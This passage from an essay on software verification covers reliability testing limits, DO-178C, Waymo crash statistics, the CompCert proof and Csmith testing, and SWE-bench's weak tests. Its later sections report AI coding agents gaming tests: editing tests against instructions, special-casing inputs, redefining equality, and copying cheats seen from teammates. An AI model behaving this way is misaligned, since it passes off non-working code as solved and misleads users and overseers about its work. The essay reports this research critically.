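$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t} \;\le\; \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,t}$$

The worst case is $\lambda = 1/t$, because a much larger rate would probably have produced a failure already and a much smaller one would do little harm. With $\theta = 0.99$, lowering this bound to $10^{-9}$ takes about 3.7 million hours without a failure, which a thousand simulators running in real time could complete in five months. With $\theta = 0.9$, it takes 41 million hours.

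This large saving depends entirely on the 99% confidence. Proof is the most natural source of such confidence, but Bentley's proof of binary search might well have persuaded an assessor to write down 99% for a faulty program. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They favoured treating proof and good practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection", but complained that nobody records how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to justify 99% rather than 90%, and 90% would require eleven times as much testing.

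Another reply is to run tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli showed that how much this helps depends on how often the system receives an input. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate is only 1.3 years. For flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, the wait is still over a million years. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made much larger simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt then became whether the simulator was faithful and the oracle correct.

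Designers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from software. British nuclear guidelines, as described in 1993, assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needing more protection had to get it from separate safeguards. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is practical for a shutdown system that a simulator can trigger repeatedly. Relying on separate safeguards is harder for an aircraft that cannot fly without its computers.

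### What DO-178C asks for instead

Airliner developers follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and accepted by aviation regulators. The billion-hour target formally excludes software faults. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software and gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

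The standard instead requires more checking when a failure could do more harm. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and Level E, for no effect on safety, has none. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

Much of this work is inspection. Reviewers compare the software's requirements with those of the aircraft system, the design with the requirements, and the code with the design. Developers keep records that link each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and they analyse properties such as the longest time a routine can take. They derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If some code is never executed, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

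Level A requires a strict form of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the altitude is below ten feet. Testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the decision while the others stay fixed. Four well-chosen tests can show this, whereas testing every combination would take eight. With twenty conditions, the minimum is 21 tests, compared with about a million for every combination.

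DO-178C therefore combines methods that miss different faults, an approach that has some support from the experiments on code reading and testing. But meeting the standard's objectives does not establish a probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini read the earlier versions as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting an insufficient substitute because nobody could demonstrate one that low. In 2011 they added that there was still little hard evidence of how much the practices recommended in safety standards improve the chances of success. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had nevertheless certified.

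Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that a standard is right not to require a number nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a middle position. He argues that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for software with modest targets or infrequent inputs. For flight control, engineers have good reason to rely on DO-178C's methods because they can't test the target directly, but that is not evidence that the methods achieve one failure in a billion hours.

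### Driverless cars: a target within reach of the rule

Human drivers set a much lower standard. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula at 95% confidence and also calculated the mileage needed when some failures occur:

| Claim about driverless cars | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
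|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to reach the smallest mileage listed for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

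Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven much of that distance, but with paying passengers. It reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The total was 271.3 million by the end of June, according to its safety page, so the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter. The fleet had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer involving any injury.

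Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, because with three crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about eight. The comparison could be wrong if the benchmark is wrong, and Waymo built the benchmark itself. It used police records for the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for all injury crashes, because people fail to report many of them, but did not raise the figure for serious crashes. Errors in these choices could shift the percentages, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result.

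The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and the headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Cars as dangerous as the average American driver of 2013 would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, with a 5% chance of causing none. The fleet has therefore only just driven far enough for a record without deaths to support the weakest claim in the table, and any death would increase the distance required. At the current pace, the fleet would take another four decades to reach 8.8 billion miles, although the pace has been rising.

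The driving conditions limit these conclusions further. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where the roads rarely have snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also changes its software, so the total covers many versions, and a new version could have a fault that earlier ones lacked.

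Crash rates can also miss a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Its recall filing listed no collisions, so the fault had not shown up in its injury figures. On 6 November 2026, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out if the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*; The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). The regulator said most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix.

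## The CompCert compiler: proved correct, then tested

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at the French research institute INRIA. A group at the University of Utah used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code. This test of a large program came close to the check on proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing.

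A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also rewrite the program to make it faster, and a mistake in any rewriting rule can change the program's results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example from GCC, a widely used free compiler. The version supplied with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

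Testing a compiled program also tests the compiler. A proof usually covers only the source code, so a faulty compiler can produce a program that doesn't behave as proved. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that makers of safety-critical software dealt with this by switching off all optimisation and reviewing the generated instructions by hand, which took time and made their programs slower.

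### What the theorem covers

Write $S \Downarrow B$ for "program $S$ runs with behaviour $B$". A behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading outside an array. Leroy proved that for every source program $S$, compiled program $C$ and behaviour $B$ that does not go wrong,

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \;\wedge\; S \Downarrow B \;\Longrightarrow\; C \Downarrow B$$

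If the compiler accepts a program, and the program runs without going wrong, the compiled version behaves the same way. Leroy excluded runs that go wrong from this guarantee so that the compiler could still optimise. For example, if a program divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program keeps running where the source program would have crashed.

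A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need. The behaviours the theorem covers do not include running time, so a correctly compiled program could still be too slow for a flight computer. The theorem also does not show that the source program does what its author wanted. Bentley's binary search, compiled with CompCert and run on a huge array, would still read outside the array, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about that run. But if someone has separately proved that the source program meets a specification, the theorem extends that result to the compiled program.

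### How the proof works

The first compiler proof dates from 1967 and covered the translation of arithmetic expressions, according to CompCert's *Context and motivations*. CompCert translates most of C in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Leroy gave each language a formal semantics, which defines mathematically what every instruction does, and proved that each pass preserves behaviour. Running two such passes in sequence also preserves behaviour, so the theorem for the whole compiler follows from the proofs for the individual passes.

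The proof for a single pass usually works by simulation. Leroy defines a relation $\sim$ between states of the original program and states of the transformed program. He then shows that whenever two states are related and the original program takes a step, the transformed program can take steps with the same input and output, after which the two programs' states are again related. Like the invariant in Bentley's proof, the relation holds throughout if it holds at the start and every step preserves it.

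Register allocation is a good example. Up to this pass, a program may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers to hold them, so variables must share. Take this fragment:

```
a = x + 1
b = a * 2
return b - x
```

Suppose the compiler puts `x` in register R1 and both `a` and `b` in R2, and that `x` is 3. After the second line, `a` is still 4 in the original program, but R2 holds 8. This mismatch is harmless because the program never reads `a` again, but a relation that required every variable to equal its register would fail here. Leroy's relation therefore requires a match only for live variables, those whose current values the program may still read. After the second line, the live variables are `b` and `x`, which match their registers, and both versions return 5. If the compiler had put `x` and `a` in the same register, the first line would have overwritten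 `x` while it was still live, and the relation would have failed at that step.

Choosing a good assignment of registers is hard, and Leroy did not prove correct the program that does it. Instead, a small checker examines the assignment in every compilation and stops the compilation if two conflicting variables share a register. The checker has been proved correct, so it is in effect a proved oracle. It only has to look for conflicts in a list, so it avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that could always decide whether two programs behave alike.

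Leroy built the proof in Coq, a proof assistant. A person enters the main steps, Coq fills in details, and a small core program rechecks the finished proof. The whole development came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. The compiler makes up 14% of the lines, the language definitions 10%, and the proof 76%. On a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at its second level of optimisation.

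Leroy also listed what users still have to take on trust. He called the formal semantics of C and of the processor's instructions perhaps the most delicate item. The list also includes the unproved parser, which reads the source text, and the unproved assembler and linker, which produce the final file. Users must also trust the tools that turned the Coq code into a running compiler, and Coq itself, which worried him least.

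### Random programs and voting compilers

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith builds each program from the top down. At each point it picks at random among the constructs the grammar allows, such as a loop or a function call, and it creates variables and functions as needed.

The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between options. If a test program contained either, it could give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses the code as it generates it, discards any fragment it cannot show to be safe, and adds run-time checks around risky operations.

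Nobody knows in advance what such a program should print. Csmith makes each one end by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, they suspected a bug in that compiler. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, but the researchers didn't have to write the second program because many teams had already written C compilers.

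Voting fails when separately written programs make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's did. Yang and colleagues looked for this but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest that compilers differ so much internally that their optimisers fail in different ways. Csmith also avoids the parts of C that the standard leaves open, where separate teams would be most likely to misread the standard in the same way. The method could not detect a mistake that all the compilers shared.

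Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown faults to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, its main free competitor. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers classed 25 as serious enough to hold up a release. The most common cause was a rewriting rule with a faulty safety check. For instance, LLVM simplified "`x` is 0 or `x` is less than −3" to "`x` is less than −3" because its check compared 0 with −3 as if both were unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large number.

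The compilers' own tests had missed these faults. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's tests raised the share of GCC's lines executed only from 75.1% to 75.6%, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the misses. As in Basili and Selby's experiment, statement coverage poorly predicted how many faults the tests would find. Yang and colleagues estimated that each fault cost less than $1,000 to find.

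### Where CompCert's faults lay

CompCert had faults too. The first made it miscompile the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code treated the numbers as unsigned and returned false. This fault and five like it were in the unproved part of the compiler that reads and simplifies the source text.

Two more bugs concerned programs that need a lot of memory for local variables. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits that the processor provides for it. The formal description of the processor had left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor without it, just as Bentley's proof was valid for a machine with unbounded integers. This time the assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

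All the wrong-code faults were therefore in parts that Leroy had listed as unproved or taken on trust. Partly in response, he extended the proof to cover the faulty conversions between number types. By early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code faults. It had none of the optimiser faults that the group had found in every other compiler.

Other explanations for this record have weaknesses. CompCert optimises less than GCC, so it has fewer places for faults, but Yang and colleagues found TCC, which barely optimises at all, much buggier than GCC. Testing can also bring a compiler close to perfection on a given kind of input. In a run of a million random programs, the newest version of LLVM produced wrong code at a rate of only 0.0002%, but only after its developers had repaired dozens of faults that Csmith had revealed. Csmith could not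 generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so its results are no evidence about how any compiler handles them. CompCert's proof applies to every program in its subset of C, whether or not a generator can produce it.

### Faults at the edges of other proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the same pattern in three research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines so that the service survives if one of them fails. The proofs concern the protocol, the rules by which the machines keep their copies consistent. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with damaged network traffic and disk errors, and found 16 faults:

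| System | Protocol | Code linking it to network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The faults came from many different wrong assumptions. Of the 11 in the linking code, five concerned communication, three disk operations, and three limits on resources such as memory and packet size. For example, Verdi's linking code assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. Verdi also erased its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash between the two steps lost everything.

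IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The program discarded duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a fault, because their definition of correct behaviour did not include that requirement. Customers would probably consider it a fault if it let a payment go through twice.

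One of IronFleet's tools had a more alarming fault. If the proving program crashed, the tool could report that verification had succeeded, whatever the code was. The IronFleet package included incompatible libraries that caused such a crash.

Only one failure began inside proved code. A Verdi server ran out of stack memory when another machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The failure occurred in a function generated from the verified source, but the proof had not covered memory use. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) concludes that people do not discover bugs in verified code. That is right if "bug" means a violation of the proved property, but not if it includes crashes like this one.

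The researchers also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 faults in their protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the three proved systems had no protocol faults, which is good evidence that proof works where people apply it. But the 12 protocol faults were among 555 reported faults, so a proof of the protocol alone would have prevented only about 2% of them. Another 390 concerned storage on individual machines or management tools.

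### The dispute over what a proof can show

Long before these studies, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". They wrote that mathematicians do not believe a theorem merely because someone has published a proof. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, rework it, generalise it and use it, and they find errors along the way. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw eleven years later. In the authors' view, proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long and dull, so nobody reads them.

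Machine checking answers much of this, because Coq's core program examines every step of CompCert's proof. People still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, but those take up about a tenth of the development. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for any real program. They also saw no reason to believe that a big verification could be the sum of many small ones. CompCert is a counterexample to the first claim, and also to the second, because its theorem is a chain of separate theorems about its passes.

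Their other objections have held up better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and the step from that idea to a formal specification is also informal, so no proof can cover it. The omission from IronFleet's specification arose at this step. Real specifications are also long and change often. De Millo and Lipton still defended their paper at an online event in 2021, where nobody on the panel opposed them, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021). In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said they had made excellent observations. He objected that they had presented only two options, sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

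The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and nobody can know by deduction alone how a physical process will turn out. He was disputing a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that one could in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction.

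In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise accepted the distinction but denied that it was fatal to verification. He argued that every use of mathematics in engineering proves something about a model and relies on evidence that the model fits. Computers are a better case than most, he argued, because people designed them to match a simple model. Other critics replied that Fetzer's argument would also make physical science impossible. Paulson adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary.

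Fetzer was right that proof cannot give certainty about a machine. It is more useful for an engineer to know how often the model is wrong and where, which the studies of CompCert and the distributed systems partly show. Most of the mismatches they found were in small pieces of code or definition next to the proof, which testers can target. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that did this and detected 13 of the 16 faults they had found. One tool tests the specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification still succeeds.

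### The price of a proof, and what AI changes

The best-known verified program after CompCert is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers reported in 2009 that proving about 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years, 11 on the kernel's own proof and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. At Fagan's rates, one person could inspect and correct that much code in about five months. The proof therefore took at least 25 times as much work as an inspection, though it also established far more.

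seL4's developers still test it. Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, told Paulson that they test the parts the proof takes as assumptions, configurations of the kernel that it does not cover, and speed. They also test proved code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, note that considerable disagreement remains about whether this way of building software is practical beyond a few expensive projects.

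AI is making formal verification more practical, because a language model can write the proof and a checker can reject it if it is wrong. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which models had to write both a program and a proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver to fill in much of the proof, which probably explains much of its lead. The best success rate on an easier task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the benchmark tasks were small and self-contained, far simpler than verifying a kernel, but the models tested are also more than a year old.

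Demand for formal verification is also growing. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) attributes the revival of interest partly to coding agents, which produce programs that nobody fully understands. When people haven't read a program, it is less of a drawback that they haven't read its proof.

The specification matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is one line long. The specification must also require the output to contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. Chapar had a fault of this kind. A check in one of its example programs could never fail, because the condition it tested was always true at that point. A model that tries thousands of candidate programs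 and proofs is more likely than a person to come across such a gap, or a fault like the one in IronFleet's tool.

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that a proof has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently. If one model writes both, a single misunderstanding can produce a wrong program that matches a wrong specification. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, observes that formal specifications are rarely complete, and that code is only as sound as the assumptions of its implementers, whether they are people or language models.

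Compilers are a favourable case for proof because the C standard described in detail what programs should do before Leroy formalised it. De Millo and colleagues cited the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. Someone who knew the railway's rules would have to write them all into the specification before a proof of the payroll program could be useful. Nobody has a complete list of rules for intelligence.

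## AI-written code: patches that pass the tests and fail review

Programmers usually start from a user's one-paragraph description of a problem, rather than a complete specification, and have to work out a good fix from the surrounding code. AI models now do much of this work, and their performance is usually measured by running tests on their code. Researchers have inspected enough of the code that passes to show how often it fails review.

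### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. A programmer resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

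The oracle is a set of tests taken from the project. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others are regression tests, which already pass. The model does not see the tests, and its patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass. The original human fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench problems. The following year OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published, as SWE-bench Verified, 500 that the engineers considered fair. AI companies soon reported their scores on it with almost every new model.

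### A patch that passed and was wrong

Seaborn is a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its routine `PolyFit` fits a curve to points stored in two columns, x and y, and one issue was a request for it to handle missing values. The gold patch drops every row in which either coordinate is missing. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a patch from an IBM coding agent instead removes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length.

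SWE-bench's test deletes the same rows from both columns, so the lengths match and the patch passes. If a row is missing only its x value, the lengths differ and the routine fails on the kind of input the issue was about. Yu and colleagues added a test with values missing only from x, which would have caught this failure.

The patch can also fit the wrong curve without raising an error. Suppose a table holds the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), but the second row is missing its x and the third its y. Dropping the missing values leaves 1, 3, 4 in the x column and 1, 2, 4 in the y column. The columns are still the same length, so the routine accepts them and pairs 3 with 2. Only a test with gaps in different rows would expose this fault.

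Whoever wrote the original test treated "missing data" as a single equivalence class, as a tester of binary search might treat all long arrays alike. A coverage report would have hinted at the problem, because the test never executes the line that raises the error.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Yu, Zhu and colleagues largely automated the search for such faults. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the AI's patch and the gold patch, which served as a pseudo-oracle, and checked by hand wherever the results differed. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 AI patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test logs had also garbled test names in more than half of the tasks, which let through 79 wrong patches. Correcting these faults changed the scores little. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to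 53.6%, level with its nearest rival, although 11 of the 45 places in the ranking changed.

Wang (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, and 7.8% of the patches it counted as correct failed the developers' full set of tests. Wang's tool also searched for inputs on which a passing patch behaves differently from the original fix, and found them for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always a mistake, because an issue often leaves room for more than one behaviour. Manual inspection showed that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, which is about 8% of all passing patches.

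Mutation testing is a more aggressive way to look for missing tests, and it checks the tests instead of the program. A tool makes many slightly altered copies of the program, called mutants, for instance by changing `<` to `<=`, and runs the tests on each. If a test fails, the tests have detected that mutant. If all of them pass, either the mutant behaves exactly like the original or there is an input that nobody has tested. In the seaborn case, one could alter the gold patch so that it drops rows with a missing y and ignores a missing x. This mutant passes SWE-bench's test because every row there that lacks an x also lacks a y, which shows that the test needs a row that lacks only an x. The drawback is that people have to look through the surviving mutants that behave like the original, since Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could always recognise them.

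Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, adapted this idea by generating plausible but wrong patches and then writing tests that reject them. They also added tests for code that the existing tests never ran. They strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The highest score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that held it dropped to fifth place. This correction is much larger than the 1.4 points in UTBoost, mainly because *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for about ten times as many tasks. Tests modelled on one reference fix can also reject a valid alternative, so the 19.78% figure may be somewhat too high.

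### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it behaves correctly. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, has studied this twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

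Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study provides little evidence about passing patches in general. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core behaviour wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. The human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even a flawed patch could save time.

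For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. Most of these patches had passed the tests. To see how consistent maintainers are, METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged long before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

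METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Some did not resolve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that a behavioural test cannot detect.

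Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after comments, and METR does not claim that the models could not do better. But the maintainers waived their usual requirement that a patch include tests, which favoured the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The study also shows that inspection can be inconsistent, since experienced maintainers rejected nearly a third of the code that their own projects had accepted.

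### Tests that reject right answers, and answers from memory

SWE-bench's tests also reject some correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

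In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't mention. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

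OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% share of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. By its count, 82 tasks are flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the share at only 5% to 10%. OpenAI's figure is more convincing because it comes from reviewing the tasks one by one.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. SWE-bench's problems and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the task and its fix word for word.

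Memory can also help a model pass an unfair test. The tests for one task in the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a statement that the parameter had been added around version 4.1. A more skilful model that had never seen Django's release notes would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem that reviewing engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is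 broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Why optimisation weakens a test set

A test set becomes less reliable when a system searches for something that passes it. Suppose that a share $c$ of the patches a system produces for a task are right, that right patches always pass, and that a wrong patch passes with probability $f$. The share of wrong patches among those that pass is then

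$$\frac{(1-c)f}{c+(1-c)f}$$

Suppose $f$, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, is 1%. If half of all patches are right, only about 1% of the passing patches are wrong. On a hard task, where one patch in a hundred is right, about half of the passing patches are wrong. If a system keeps trying until a patch passes, its score on such tasks approaches 100%, but only about half of its solutions work. Training can make this worse by raising $f$, because rewarding a model for passing tests reinforces any method of passing them.

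*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. It altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, an altered test might require that 7 not be prime. A program that follows the description fails such a test, so a model can pass only by cheating. The instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of similarly altered problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming exercises.

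Some models edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote special cases, such as a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. A few solutions redefined the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer accordingly. Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

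Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved honest performance, but models could still write code that handled the tests as special cases. On SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag the problem for a person and stop. Since SWE-bench itself hides its tests, these results don't show that models got high scores there by cheating. They matter more for everyday programming, where an agent can usually read and change a project's tests.

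Agents also increasingly work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on ImpossibleBench problems with 20,111 agents, all told not to write special cases for tests. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat.

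Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so developers can evidently train models that resist this. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task in the team experiments had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rates therefore don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

### The strain on reviewers

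If tests miss so much, someone has to read the code, but AI writes it faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

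The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also dropped, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

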